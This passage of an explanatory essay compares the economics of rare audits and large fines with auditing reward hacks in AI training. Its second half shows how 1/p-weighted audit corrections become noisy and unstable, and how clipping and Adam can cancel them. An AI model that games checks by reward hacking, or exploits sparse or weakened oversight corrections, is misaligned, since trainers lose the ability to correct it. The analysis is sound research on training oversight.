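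The rule also pays less to people who guess at random. If every question has two possible answers, a guesser gets all three hidden questions right one time in eight and earns 10 cents on average, compared with 40 under the additive rule. Shah and Zhou prove that no other rule with the right incentives pays guessers so little, and that theirs is the only such rule that pays the minimum whenever all of a worker's hidden answers are wrong. In preliminary experiments with more than 900 worker-task pairs, error rates fell significantly, often by half or more, and the total cost was the same or lower.

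Stigler's problem returns in a mild form, because a worker whose payment is already zero has no reason to avoid further mistakes. Hiding the known questions among the ordinary ones reduces the problem, since the worker cannot tell whether an earlier mistake was on a known question. Suppose three of thirty questions are known ones. A worker's only wrong answer then costs 8 cents on average (10% of 80 cents). After ten wrong answers, there is still a 28% chance that all of them were on ordinary questions, and an eleventh costs about 3.4 cents on average.

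## When do attitudes to risk, or mistakes, undo the case?

Most people are risk-averse about large losses, meaning that they prefer a certain loss to a gamble with the same average loss. This does society no harm if audits are always accurate and everyone complies, because nobody then pays the fine or bears any risk. Only people who break the rule face the small chance of a ruinous fine, and they can avoid it by complying. Risk aversion even helps the authority, because a risk-averse person will give up a gain of €100 to escape a fine that averages much less than €100.

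The size of this effect depends on how strongly people dislike risk. Take a person who would pay about €5 to get out of a coin toss for €100. Economists often represent such a person by the utility function −e^(−aw), where w is wealth and a measures risk aversion, here 0.001 per euro. Breaking the rule brings a gain of g, followed by a fine of F with probability p. Setting the average utility of this gamble equal to the utility of complying gives the lowest audit probability that deters the person:

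p = (e^(ag) − 1) / (e^(aF) − 1).

For a risk-neutral person, the answer was g/F. The table compares the two answers for a gain of €100. Its last three columns apply when everyone is risk-averse and some people violate anyway.

| Fine F | p needed, risk-neutral | p needed, risk-averse | Average fine per violator | Cost of risk per violator | Total cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 | 100% | 100% | €100 | €0 | €50.00 |
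| €200 | 50% | 47.5% | €95 | €5 | €24.25 |
| €500 | 20% | 16.2% | €81 | €19 | €10.00 |
| €1,000 | 10% | 6.1% | €61 | €39 | €6.94 |
| €2,000 | 5% | 1.6% | €33 | €67 | €7.53 |
| €5,000 | 2% | 0.07% | €4 | €96 | €9.68 |

With a fine of €5,000, the authority can deter these risk-averse people by auditing fewer than one in a thousand, whereas it would need to audit one in fifty to deter risk-neutral people.

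### People who violate anyway

The risk of a large penalty becomes a burden when the threat leaves some people undeterred. In *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, Polinsky and Shavell (1979) studied acts that some people ought to commit because they gain more than others lose. For example, keeping a contract may cost a supplier far more than breaking it would cost the customer. The law should make the supplier take the customer's loss into account without preventing the breach.

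In their model, people differ in how much they would gain, and the authority chooses p and F to make everyone as well off as possible after paying for audits. If people are risk-neutral, the largest fine is still best, and those who gain enough go ahead. If they are risk-averse, those who go ahead face a gamble they dislike. A smaller fine with more frequent audits can then be better, even though the audits cost more.

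Every row of the table deters people who would gain up to €100, so a violator finds the threat in each row as bad as losing €100 for certain. But with a fine of €5,000, the government collects less than €4 per violator on average. The other €96 or so is a loss to the violator that nobody else receives, so the fine is no longer just a transfer of money.

For the last column, suppose that an audit costs €50 and that 10% of people gain more than €100 and violate. The total is the audit costs plus the cost of risk. It leaves out the gains and the harm because they are the same in every row. Of the fines in the table, €1,000 gives the lowest total. If nobody violated, only the audit costs would remain, and the largest fine would give the lowest total. If audits cost a few cents each, the authority would do best to audit everyone and fine violators €100.

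Contract breaches are a special case, since most people want no theft or tax evasion at all. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (Kaplow, 1989) shows that the problem arises for such acts too, because deterring every offender may cost more than it is worth, and those who remain undeterred bear risk. The authority can respond by reducing the fine or by spending more on audits so that fewer people offend.

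Kaplow illustrates both responses with one population. Everyone owns €12,000, and the act does €1,000 of harm. Nine people in ten would gain €100 from it, and the tenth would gain €1,000. If they are risk-neutral, the authority should deter the nine with the largest possible fine and an audit probability of 0.83%. It should ignore the tenth, whose gain equals the harm.

Now suppose people are risk-averse. If audits are very cheap, the authority should deter everybody, with an audit probability of 3.9% and a fine of 13, which takes all of an offender's wealth, including the gain. Even the tenth person, whose act does no net harm, is worth deterring, because then nobody bears the risk of a fine. If audits are more expensive, deterring everybody would cost almost as much as all the harm it prevents. The best fine is then 9.84, below the maximum of about 11.9, with an audit probability of 0.6%.

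In this last case both the fine and the audit probability are lower than for risk-neutral people, because risk aversion adds so much deterrence. So a reason to lower fines is not always a reason to audit more. The best fine is still more than four fifths of the maximum. Kaplow observes that most real fines are far smaller than violators' wealth, and doubts that concern about risk can justify fines that low, since raising them slightly would add hardly any risk.

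These results would change if offenders could insure against fines at a fair price. They would buy full cover and behave like risk-neutral people, which would remove both the burden of risk and the extra deterrence.

### Wrongful penalties

With accurate audits, only people who chose to break the rules risk the penalty. If audits sometimes condemn honest people, everyone faces that risk, and the authority can't remove it by deterring more violations.

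Suppose that an audit of an honest person wrongly finds a violation 2% of the time, and that the authority keeps pF at €100. An honest person then pays F with probability 0.02p. The average is 0.02pF, or €2, whatever the audit probability. But since F is 100/p,

variance = 0.02pF² − 2² = 200/p − 4.

| Audit probability p | Fine F | Honest people fined, per million | Average wrongful fine | Variance | Standard deviation |
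|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €500 | 4,000 | €2 | 996 | €32 |
| 2% | €5,000 | 400 | €2 | 9,996 | €100 |
| 0.2% | €50,000 | 40 | €2 | 99,996 | €316 |

Honest people pay €2 million in total in every row. That total is spread over 4,000 people in the top row, who each lose an amount that most could recover from, and over 40 people in the bottom row, who may each lose everything they own. The risk-averse person from the first table would pay about €2.60 to avoid the risk in the top row and about €57 to avoid the risk in the middle row.

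Mistakes also weaken deterrence. What matters to a potential violator is the difference between the expected fine for violating and the expected fine for complying. If audits miss a share m of violations and wrongly condemn a share w of honest people, a risk-neutral person complies if

pF(1 − m − w) ≥ g.

With m at 10% and w at 2%, the authority needs about 14% more audits than it would with perfect accuracy. In this formula, a given rate of either error reduces deterrence by the same amount. In a laboratory game by Rizzolli and Stanca, however, wrongful penalties reduced deterrence more than missed violations did, according to *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015).

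Large fines can also make people avoid lawful acts that an auditor might mistake for violations. Block and Gerety (1987), in *Deterring Collusion*, mention the objection that heavy fines for price fixing might discourage legitimate business practices. They add that if an authority can make mistakes, a large penalty with a low chance of detection is not obviously the best way to control cartels.

In AI training, an audit can wrongly flag a correct program as a hack. The program then receives the full correction of k/p, which is fifty times k when the trainer audits one program in fifty.

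### Judges who hesitate

We have so far assumed that the share of wrongful penalties is fixed, but judges and juries can reduce it by demanding stronger evidence. They have more reason to do so when a mistake would ruin somebody. The economist James Andreoni showed in 1991 that if courts become reluctant enough to convict, a higher fine can reduce deterrence.

Feess and colleagues describe the judge's decision with a simple condition. Let π be the chance that the accused is innocent, A the amount stolen, and α how much the judge minds punishing an innocent person compared with letting a guilty one go. The judge convicts if

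παF ≤ (1 − π)A.

Suppose α is 1 and the accused may have stolen €100. With a fine of €500, the judge convicts if guilt is at least five times as likely as innocence, or at least 83% likely. With a fine of €5,000, guilt must be at least 98% likely. The larger fine still deters a risk-neutral thief better unless convictions fall to less than a tenth of their previous rate, so Andreoni's reversal occurs only if courts become much less likely to convict.

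Feess and colleagues tested the idea with 144 participants in Bonn, most of them students. They paired each potential thief with a judge. The thief could take €4.80 set aside for a children's charity. In some rounds, money the thief left alone had a 50% chance of vanishing by accident. The judge saw only whether the money was gone, and could then impose a fine of €2.40 or €7.20, depending on the round.

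Judges punished significantly less often under the high fine when the money could vanish by accident, but the size of the fine made no significant difference when it couldn't. In one part of the experiment, judges decided in advance whether to punish for each possible number of thieves in the room. With four thieves among twelve people, missing money was equally likely to mean theft or accident. Under the low fine, 18 of 34 judges were willing to punish at those odds or lower, compared with 14 of 33 under the high fine. Judges' reluctance to impose the higher fine weakened its deterrent effect.

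Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, found no such hesitation in a similar game. Their punishers responded to the quality of the evidence but not to the size of the penalty. Potential violators were strongly influenced by how likely they thought punishment was, but not by its size. Courts' reluctance is a plausible limit on large fines, but laboratory support for it is mixed.

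### Penalties that seem unfair

People may object to an extreme penalty even when the offender is certainly guilty. *The Fairness of Sanctions* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2000) gives the example of double parking that does $10 of harm. A fine of $10,000 with an audit probability of 0.1% makes the expected fine equal to the harm, but people might consider even $100 unfair. If $100 is the most they will accept, the authority has to catch 10% of offenders.

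The article adds people's opinions about fair punishment to the usual model of enforcement. It assumes that people feel better or worse depending on how the state punishes others, and that there is one penalty they consider fairest. It counts fairness only as far as people care about it, not as a moral principle in its own right.

In the article's numerical example, a violation does $1,000 of harm, each violator owns $10,000, and the public considers $1,500 the fairest fine. Public displeasure grows with the square of the fine's distance from $1,500, and is equivalent to a loss of $225 when a violator goes free and $7,225 when one pays $10,000. Potential violators' gains are spread evenly between zero and $2,000, and each percentage point of audit probability costs $10 per person. If nobody cared about fairness, the best policy would be a fine of $10,000 with an audit probability of 8%. When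 the public's displeasure is included, the best policy is a fine of about $3,840 with an audit probability of about 17%.

An authority that lowers the fine for the sake of fairness may also prefer to audit less. Each extra audit deters less when the fine is lower, so the authority may tolerate more violations instead of auditing more.

### Do offenders like risk?

These arguments assume that most people dislike risk, but offenders might be different. The view that certain punishment prevents crime better than severe punishment goes back to Beccaria (1764), according to *Forfeiture of Illegal Gains, Attempts, and Implied Risk Preferences* (Mungan and Klick, 2014). Becker inferred that if offenders do react more strongly to p than to F, they must like risk. Raising p by 1% adds as much to the expected penalty as raising F by 1%, but the larger fine makes the gamble riskier. A risk-averse offender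 should therefore react more strongly to the fine, and a risk-neutral offender should react equally to both.

Studies of crime rates generally support Beccaria. Mungan and Klick cite work by Lee and McCrary in which crime responded more strongly to the chance of arrest than to the expected sentence length, sometimes by a factor of ten. Mungan and Klick also warn that governments rarely change penalties as sharply as they change police numbers, so the effect of severity may just be harder to detect.

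Even if the pattern is real, Becker's inference that offenders like risk may fail, because a higher chance of arrest can affect more than the expected fine. Suppose a thief steals €300 and has a 10% chance of being arrested, which would mean returning the money and paying a €500 fine. The theft is worth €220 on average (300 − 30 − 50). Raising the chance of arrest by a tenth, to 11%, lowers this to €212, while raising the fine by a tenth, to €550, lowers it only to €215. A risk-neutral thief therefore reacts more to certainty than to severity, and a slightly risk-averse one may too. This explanation works only if severity means the fine alone. If severity includes the returned money, a stronger reaction to certainty would still imply a liking for risk.

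Mungan and Klick suggest testing the explanation by comparing crimes. It should apply more to thefts of goods that take time to sell than to thefts of cash, and hardly at all to assault, where the offender has nothing to return. Extra police may also interrupt crimes before the offender gains anything, which a longer sentence cannot do.

Offenders may also respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity because they discount the future. If each year in prison matters 10% less to an offender than the year before, doubling a sentence from ten to twenty years makes it only 35% worse for them, whereas doubling the chance of conviction doubles the expected loss. *Discounting and Criminals' Implied Risk Preferences* argues that offenders who discount future money can respond more to certainty without liking risk. Prison also takes away things other than money, and a person who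 dislikes financial gambles may feel differently about gambling with time.

People may also misjudge probabilities. Someone who treats any chance below 5% as zero will ignore an enormous fine at p = 4% but may respond to a modest one at 6%. Still, Dhami and al-Nowaihi prove that Becker's policy of rare, heavy punishment remains the best under two leading theories in which people do not weigh outcomes by their true probabilities, provided that penalties can be severe enough. Under one of these theories, prospect theory, people may also take risks to avoid a loss. Block and Gerety cite a survey by Kahneman and Tversky in which 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing $4,000 to a certain loss of $3,000, even though the gamble loses $3,200 on average. Someone who sees compliance as a certain loss might take a similar chance with an auditor.

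### Laboratory tests of certainty and severity

In a laboratory, researchers can change p and F while keeping their product constant, as Wang, Du and colleagues did with language models. In Block and Gerety's 1987 experiment, 24 students in six groups acted as companies bidding to sell a product. Before each round, they could talk and agree on a high price. If the winning price was above cost, a draw from a bingo cage decided whether the whole group paid a penalty. The settings included a 10% chance of losing $25, a 25% chance of losing $10 and a 50% chance of losing $5, each with an expected penalty of $2.50. The stakes were substantial, as students earned about a quarter of their usual monthly income in the experiment.

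Block and Gerety (1995), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Differences between Student and Prisoner Reactions*, report experiments in which larger penalties deterred students more effectively than more frequent ones, while prisoners responded much more to the certainty of punishment. This fits Becker's inference that offenders like risk. However, Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, points out that Block and Gerety found no difference between the two groups' attitudes to risk when they measured them with hypothetical choices.

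Friesen's own experiment, with 139 Australian students, removed the group discussions. Each student made 30 separate decisions about whether to pay for compliance or risk an inspection and a fine. Beforehand, the students chose between lotteries with real prizes, and their choices showed that 83% were risk-averse and only 4% liked risk.

In 16 of the decisions, complying cost more than the expected fine, so only risk-averse people should have complied. Friesen made ten comparisons in which inspections became more frequent and fines smaller, with the expected fine unchanged. Compliance fell significantly in six, rose in two (significantly in one), and showed no clear change in the other two. After adjusting for differences between students, each extra percentage point of inspection probability lowered compliance by almost one percentage point. Students who had made more cautious lottery choices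 also complied more often. When complying cost less than the expected fine, so that both risk-averse and risk-neutral people should have complied, the balance between inspection probability and fine size usually made no difference.

Two other experiments that Friesen describes involved groups. Anderson and Stafford (2003) let participants contribute to a fund that benefited everyone, and punished some of those who contributed too little. Contributions responded more to the size of the punishment than to its probability. In a simulated market for pollution permits, Murphy and Stranlund (2007) compared a low and a high chance of detection with the same expected penalty, and found no difference in compliance.

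Students do not always respond more to severity than to certainty. In Nagin and Pogarsky's experiment on quiz cheating, certainty deterred them more, although Friesen doubts that certainty and severity were changed by equal amounts. Two earlier tax experiments, from 1978 and 1982, contradicted each other, and Block and Gerety criticize both for giving participants weak incentives.

A more recent experiment, *Causal inference and cognitive-behavioral integration deficits drive stable variation in human punishment sensitivity*, found that mild but frequent punishment led to more avoidance than severe but infrequent punishment. Its roughly 270 participants had to learn from experience which actions led to punishment. The difference between the groups accounted for about 6% of the variation in behaviour. Rarer punishment also made participants more likely to belong to a group the researchers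 called "compulsive" and less likely to belong to one called "sensitive".

The findings disagree partly because the participants were different kinds of people, and probably also because they learned the probability in different ways. Friesen told students the inspection probability and the fine before each decision, so a cautious student could respond to a large fine without having paid one. People who learn probabilities from experience often give too little weight to rare events, because they seldom encounter them.

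Uncertainty about the probability of punishment can also deter. Feess and colleagues report that in an experiment by DeAngelo and Charness (2012), framed as a choice about speeding on a road, participants committed fewer violations when they were unsure how likely punishment was. An authority may therefore deter more violations by keeping its audit rate secret, at least among people who know that audits take place.

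Real drivers seem to learn a good deal from being caught. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, followed more than a million cars through speed-camera records. After a driver received a ticket, the rate of speeding fell by a third and repeat offences fell by 70%, while a higher fine had only a limited additional effect. This comparison did not hold the expected fine constant, so it does not directly contradict Friesen's result. But unlike the students, who saw the odds on a screen, the drivers were not told their chance of being caught. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach note that governments usually publish penalties, while the amount of monitoring is much harder to observe.

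## What does a weight of 1/p do to a training step?

A short calculation gives the effect of a weighted audit on a single training step, because the audit changes the model's parameters by arithmetic rather than by influencing a choice, as a fine does with drivers and students.

Take one of the model's billions of parameters. Each step changes it by

η × gradient,

where η is the step size, also called the learning rate, which the trainer chooses. The step uses a batch of N examples. Let gᵢ be the gradient that example i would contribute if the trainer audited it. With full auditing, the step uses the mean of all N values.

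### The estimator

Now suppose that the trainer audits each example with probability p, multiplies the gradient of every audited example by 1/p, and counts the others as zero. The estimated gradient is

ĝ = (1/N) × (sum of gᵢ/p over the audited examples).

Example i contributes p × (gᵢ/p) = gᵢ on average, because the audit probability cancels as it does with a fine of k/p. The estimate ĝ is therefore unbiased, since its average is the mean of all N gradients, as with full auditing.

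Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced this estimator in 1952 for sample surveys. Montaquila and Kalton show in *Sampling from Finite Populations* that 1/p is the only fixed weight that works, because p times the weight has to equal one. The probability may differ between examples. Business surveys often sample large firms at a higher rate than small ones, and a small firm selected with a one-in-fifty chance counts as fifty firms.

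In reinforcement learning, an output's gradient is its advantage (its score relative to a baseline) times the direction that makes the output more probable. Weighting the correction to a score by 1/p therefore weights the correction to the gradient by 1/p too. Li and colleagues prove that the average gradient then equals that of a full audit, if the baseline is the mean score of the outputs sampled for the same prompt. Whether the trainer audits those outputs together or separately affects the noise in the gradient but not its average, provided each output has the same audit probability.

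Moya and colleagues derive the estimator for reward hacks. It estimates which parameter change would make hacks more probable, so that training can make the opposite change. Each hack that an audit catches contributes the parameter change that would make that hack more probable, divided by its audit probability. Correct outputs and unaudited ones contribute zero. The sum is divided by the total number of outputs, audited or not. Outputs that fail the cheap check need no audit, because a hack by definition passes it.

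### Noise depends on the number of audits

By the same calculation as for the fine, the square of an example's contribution averages E[g²]/p, where E means the average over examples. With N independent examples,

variance of ĝ = (1/N) × (E[g²]/p − E[g]²).

When p is small, the first term is much larger than the second, and the variance is close to E[g²]/(pN). Since pN is the expected number of audits, the noise depends almost entirely on how many audits the trainer carries out, however many examples it leaves unaudited.

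Suppose the mean gradient is 0.1 and the second moment, E[g²], is 1. The signal is the mean gradient, and the noise is the standard deviation of the estimate. The values in the last column hold if the noise follows a bell curve.

| Examples N | Audit probability p | Audits pN | Noise | Signal ÷ noise | Steps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 0.031 | 3.2 | 0.07% |
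| 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.32 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 0.032 | 3.2 | 0.08% |

With ten audits per step, more than a third of the steps move the parameter the wrong way. In the last row, the trainer recovers the original accuracy at the same audit probability, but only by going back to 1,000 audits.

The weight corrects the average but adds no information. If the trainer averaged the gradients of only the ten audited examples, the estimate would have almost the same ratio of signal to noise. The weight matters when the trainer combines the audits with a check that scores every output. Without the weight, at an audit probability of 1%, the audits' total correction would be a hundredth of its proper size, and the other check would dominate the update.

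Becker's risk-neutral offenders respond only to the average fine. A trainer can also preserve the average by weighting each audit by 1/p, but each training step uses a single estimate, which may be far from that average.

*Don't Match the Noise* (Farahi and Vashistha, 2026) shows the same dependence on the number of audits in a more complicated problem, comparing two datasets when one contains measurement errors. Farahi and Vashistha measure a random sample of the faulty data exactly and use it to correct the whole comparison. The correction is unbiased, and its variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of exact measurements.

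Noise also slows learning when the direction is right on average, because a step that goes too far can make the model worse. Let the loss be the quantity that training tries to reduce, and let L be the most sharply it curves anywhere. A general result in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) implies that, with an unbiased gradient, one step reduces the loss on average by at least

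η × E[g]² − ½ × η² × L × E[ĝ²].

With L = 1 and 1,000 examples, this guarantees progress for step sizes up to about 1.8 with full auditing, but only up to about 0.18 with 1% auditing. The best guaranteed progress per step is also ten times smaller.

### Rare failures

Most audits find nothing wrong if failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of outputs are failures that pass the cheap check, and that the trainer audits 1% of all outputs. The chance that an output is both a failure and audited is one in 10,000. The chance that a batch of 1,000 contains at least one caught failure is

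1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

In about nine steps in ten, the trainer therefore corrects no failures, although each batch contains ten on average and the cheap check rewards them. When the trainer does catch a failure, it gives that failure a weight of 100. A full audit would typically correct ten failures in that step, each with a weight of 1, so the single caught failure has about ten times their total weight. The correction also targets that particular failure, which may differ from the others.

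Over 40 steps, the model produces about 400 failures and the trainer catches about four. In about a quarter of runs, the trainer catches two or fewer, so the total correction is at most half of what it should be. In about a fifth, it catches six or more, and the correction is at least 1.5 times what it should be.

Moya and colleagues warn that small audit probabilities make their estimator's weights large and its estimates noisy, and that the correction from a single batch may fail to reduce hacking. They conclude that a reliable correction requires controlling the variance.

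### Overshooting

A large weight can also make training unstable. Let x be the distance between a parameter and its best value, and let the loss be ½hx², where h is the curvature. The gradient then pulls the parameter back with strength hx, so a fully audited step changes the error from x to

(1 − ηh)x.

The error shrinks if the step size η is below 2/h. With a larger step size, the parameter moves past its best value and ends up further from it than it started.

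Now suppose that each step uses one example, which the trainer audits with probability p. Without an audit, the error stays at x. With an audit, it becomes (1 − ηh/p)x. The squared error is therefore multiplied on average by

(1 − p) + p(1 − ηh/p)² = 1 − 2ηh + η²h²/p.

This factor is below one only if

η < 2p/h.

At an audit probability p of 1%, the largest stable step size is a hundredth of what it would be with full auditing. Learning is fastest at half this limit, where the average squared error falls by a fraction p per step, so rarer audits slow learning even with the best step size.

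With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, an unweighted audit reduces an error of 1 to 0.9. With a weight of 100, the new error is

1 − 0.1 × 100 × 1 = −9.

The next audit turns an error of −9 into 81. The estimate is still unbiased, so the expected error after the first step is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−9) = 0.9, the same as with full auditing. However, the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.8.

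*Stochastic learning flow* (2026) explains the general reason. Each step multiplies a parameter's variance by (1 − ηh)², and variation in h from batch to batch raises the average of this square. The paper also notes that a typical run can sometimes remain stable when the average over all runs does not. This does not help in the example, because the steps without an audit do not reduce the error.

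Larger batches loosen the limit. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derive the exact limit for batches of any size when the best parameters suit every example at once. If all examples have the same curvature, their formula gives

η < (2/h) × N/(N + 1/p − 1).

With one example per step, the limit is again 2p/h. With 1,000 examples and 1% auditing, or about ten audits per step, it is 91% of 2/h. With 100 examples and one audit per step, it is about half of 2/h. But if only failures lead to a correction, p must be replaced by the chance that an output both fails and is audited. With the figures from the rare-failure example, the limit drops to 9% of 2/h, even with 1,000 outputs per batch.

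If the best parameter value does not suit every example, gradients from individual examples keep moving the parameter, so it never settles. With a step size of 0.1, a curvature of 1, a second moment of 1 and batches of 1,000, the parameter varies around its best value with a standard deviation of about 0.007 under full auditing and 0.07 at an audit probability of 1%. To get back to 0.007, the trainer has to reduce the step size to about 0.001, so auditing 1% of examples can require a step size about 100 times smaller, even with large batches.

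Many training methods also use momentum, which carries over a fraction of each step into the next. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) finds that its effect depends on the noise. With a fraction of 0.9 and little noise, the limit rises from 2/h to 3.8/h. When noise dominates, the same momentum acts like a step size ten times as large. With one example per step, the limit then falls to about 0.2p/h, because a heavily weighted audit keeps pushing the parameter for many steps.

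A quadratic is only an approximation to a language model's loss, but it can be a good one. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model to predict text. A quadratic fitted late in the run predicted the loss accurately over roughly the next 5–10% of training, although the approximation failed early in training. With small and medium batches, training also ran close to the limit that noise sets on the step size. They used no audits, but anyone training that close to the limit would probably have to reduce the step size before adding weights of 100.

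### Multiplying an example or repeating it

Overshooting comes from how the trainer applies the weight. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (Karampatziakis and Langford, 2010) argues that an example with a weight of 100 should count as 100 copies of itself. If the trainer took a separate step for each copy, it would compute a new gradient each time, and the gradient would shrink along with the error. With a step size of 0.1, the 100 steps would reduce an error of 1 to 0.9^100, or less than 0.0001. Multiplying the first gradient by 100 instead assumes that the gradient stays the same however far the parameter moves.

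For simple linear models, they found a formula that replaces the repeated steps with a single calculation, gives nearly the same result, and never overshoots. They tested it on four collections of text, using a method that requests only some of the labels and weights each by one over the probability of requesting it. With plain multiplication, this method needed about twice as many labels as training on every label did for two of the collections. With the new formula, it needed fewer labels than training on every label did for all four. *Implicit Interpretation of Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2023) later proved a better worst-case bound for such updates than for ordinary gradient descent.

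The drawback is that the formula's step is biased. When an audit occurs, the formula moves the parameter by about 1, which reduces an error of 1 almost to zero, whereas the unbiased method moves it by 10. With 1% auditing, the formula's average move per step is therefore about 0.01, compared with 0.1 under full auditing.

### What unbiasedness requires

Every output that could be a failure must have some chance of being audited. If the trainer never audits programs longer than 500 lines, hacks in those programs contribute nothing to the correction, and a larger weight on the shorter programs does not make up for the missing audits.

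The trainer must also know the probability of an audit. Suppose it selects 1% of outputs, but its engineers abandon half of the audits of long programs because they take too long. Long programs then have a 0.5% chance of a completed audit, so their weight should be 200. With a weight of 100, they receive half the correction they should. Survey statisticians face the same problem when people don't answer, and Montaquila and Kalton describe the usual remedy, which is to increase the weights of similar people who did answer.

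The audit probability may still depend on what the trainer can already see, such as the length of a program. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026), which uses human audits to measure how often AI agents succeed, requires a rule fixed before the audits begin and an independent random draw for each case. Its estimate is then unbiased even if the model that predicts the unaudited results is wrong. An engineer who audits whatever looks suspicious may find more hacks, but nobody can calculate the right weights for those audits.

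In training, the outputs must also come from the current model, since older outputs reflect the hacks it produced in the past. Even then, only the gradient is unbiased, because Adam (a widely used optimiser), clipping and some kinds of normalisation transform the gradient before it changes the parameters.

Finally, the audits must be accurate, especially when failures are rare. Suppose that 1% of outputs are failures, and that audits miss 10% of failures and wrongly flag 2% of good outputs. Among 10,000 audited outputs, the audits flag 90 failures and 198 good outputs, so more than two thirds of the corrections discourage good outputs. More audits would reduce the noise in the corrections, but their average would still be wrong.

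## Do optimisers apply a large weight in full?

A weight of 1/p makes the average gradient right, but an optimiser still has to turn that gradient into parameter changes. Common optimisers limit the length of the gradient or divide it by its recent size. GRPO, a popular reinforcement learning method, also rescales the scores before training computes any gradient. All these operations weaken large signals more than small ones, so a correction with a weight of 50 can have far less than 50 times the effect of an unweighted one.

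### Clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient that is longer than a threshold c and keeps its direction. Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, write it as

clip(g) = g × min(1, c/‖g‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. Trainers use clipping because one huge gradient can ruin a model. GPT-3 and Llama 2 both trained with a threshold of 1, according to the settings that Heilman and Mohanty (2026) quote in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*.

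A heavily weighted audit produces just such a gradient. Suppose that full auditing would add a correction of k to every step. If the trainer audits only a share p of steps and weights each correction by 1/p, the average correction after clipping is

p × min(k/p, c) = min(k, pc).

Once k/p exceeds c, the average correction is pc, and a larger weight no longer raises it. With k = 0.5 and c = 1, an audit probability of 1% requires a correction of 50. Clipping cuts this to 1, so the average is 0.01, a fiftieth of the intended 0.5.

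If an optimiser applies only part of an audit's weight, the direction of training can reverse. Suppose the routine check pushes a parameter towards a hack by 0.3 at every step, while the audits push it back by 0.5 per step on average. The table shows the average push towards the hack, which should be −0.2 if the optimiser applies the full weight.

| Share of steps with an audit | Weighted correction | Average push without clipping | Average push with c = 1 |
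|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 50% | −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 20% | −2.5 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| 1% | −50 | −0.2 | +0.29 |

If the routine check's push is h, even an unlimited weight on the audit reverses that push only if the audit probability p is above h/(h + c), which is 23% here. The same formula gave the one-in-six audit probability for a person with €500 in savings who must also return a gain of €100.

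Clipping acts on the average gradient of a whole batch, so this problem is worst when most batches contain no caught hack. If every batch contains dozens of them, the gradient is similar from step to step. Koloskova and colleagues show that clipping a noiseless gradient only slows training.

They prove that, with noise, even an arbitrarily small step size may not remove the error from clipping. In their example, the best value of a parameter is −a for a share p of the data and 0 for the rest, so the best compromise is −pa, or −1 when a = 100 and p = 1%. With a clipping threshold of 1, training instead settles at about −0.01, where the rare clipped gradients balance the frequent small ones.

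The error disappears if the threshold is higher than any gradient that can occur, but clipping then gives no protection. In *U-Clip*, Elesedy and Hutter (2023) suggest saving the part that clipping removes and adding it to the next gradient. In the bottom row of the table, this would spread a correction of 50 over about 38 steps, and the average push would be right again. They prove that the accumulated error stays below a constant. However, the later parts of the correction come from a gradient computed on an older version of the model, and the paper's experiments were on image classification.

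### Adam and rare large gradients

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradients and one of their squares:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then changes the parameter by −α × m/√v, where α is the step size. The settings β₁ and β₂ control how slowly past values fade from the averages. The average of squares covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β₂) steps, which is 20 steps for GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were all trained with β₂ = 0.95, and 1,000 steps at the common default of 0.999.

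Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the updates, because m and √v both grow a hundredfold. A single gradient G also has a limited effect, even if it is much larger than all earlier gradients. In that case m becomes (1 − β₁)G and √v becomes √(1 − β₂) × G, so G cancels out of m/√v. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, the parameter moves by about 0.45α on that step and by at most about 6α in total as m fades, however large G is. Once G's contribution to v has also faded, a small but steady gradient in the opposite direction moves the parameter back by α per step, so about six steps are enough to undo the correction.

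Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, proved that this can send training the wrong way. In their example, the gradient is

C with probability (1 + δ)/(C + 1), and −1 otherwise,

where δ is small and positive. The average is

(C + 1) × (1 + δ)/(C + 1) − 1 = δ.

Training moves against the gradient, so the parameter should fall to the bottom of its allowed range of −1 to 1. In the auditing analogy, the gradient of −1 is the routine check's steady push towards a hack, and C is a rare, weighted correction that slightly outweighs that push.

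Adam behaves differently, which is easiest to see without the momentum term (β₁ = 0). A large gradient then moves the parameter by at most α/√(1 − β₂). Large gradients arrive about once every C steps, so their average contribution per step shrinks in proportion to 1/C. The average of v is about C, so the small gradients, which arrive at almost every step, typically move the parameter by about α/√C. When C is large enough, the small gradients outweigh the large ones and the parameter drifts upwards. The full proof shows that this still happens with the momentum term included.

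Reddi and colleagues also simulated a gradient of 1,010 with probability 1% and −10 otherwise, which averages 0.2. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, Adam moved the parameter to the wrong end of the range, and it did the same when the large gradient came once every 101 steps. The table shows the movement over one such cycle, again without momentum. The gradients in the table are divided by ten, which doesn't change Adam's movement.

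| Optimiser | Right way, from one gradient of 101 | Wrong way, from 100 gradients of −1 | Net movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient descent | 101 | 100 | 1 right |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.9999 | 9.98 | 9.90 | 0.07 right |
| Adam, β₂ = 0.999 | 9.76 | 9.91 | 0.15 wrong |
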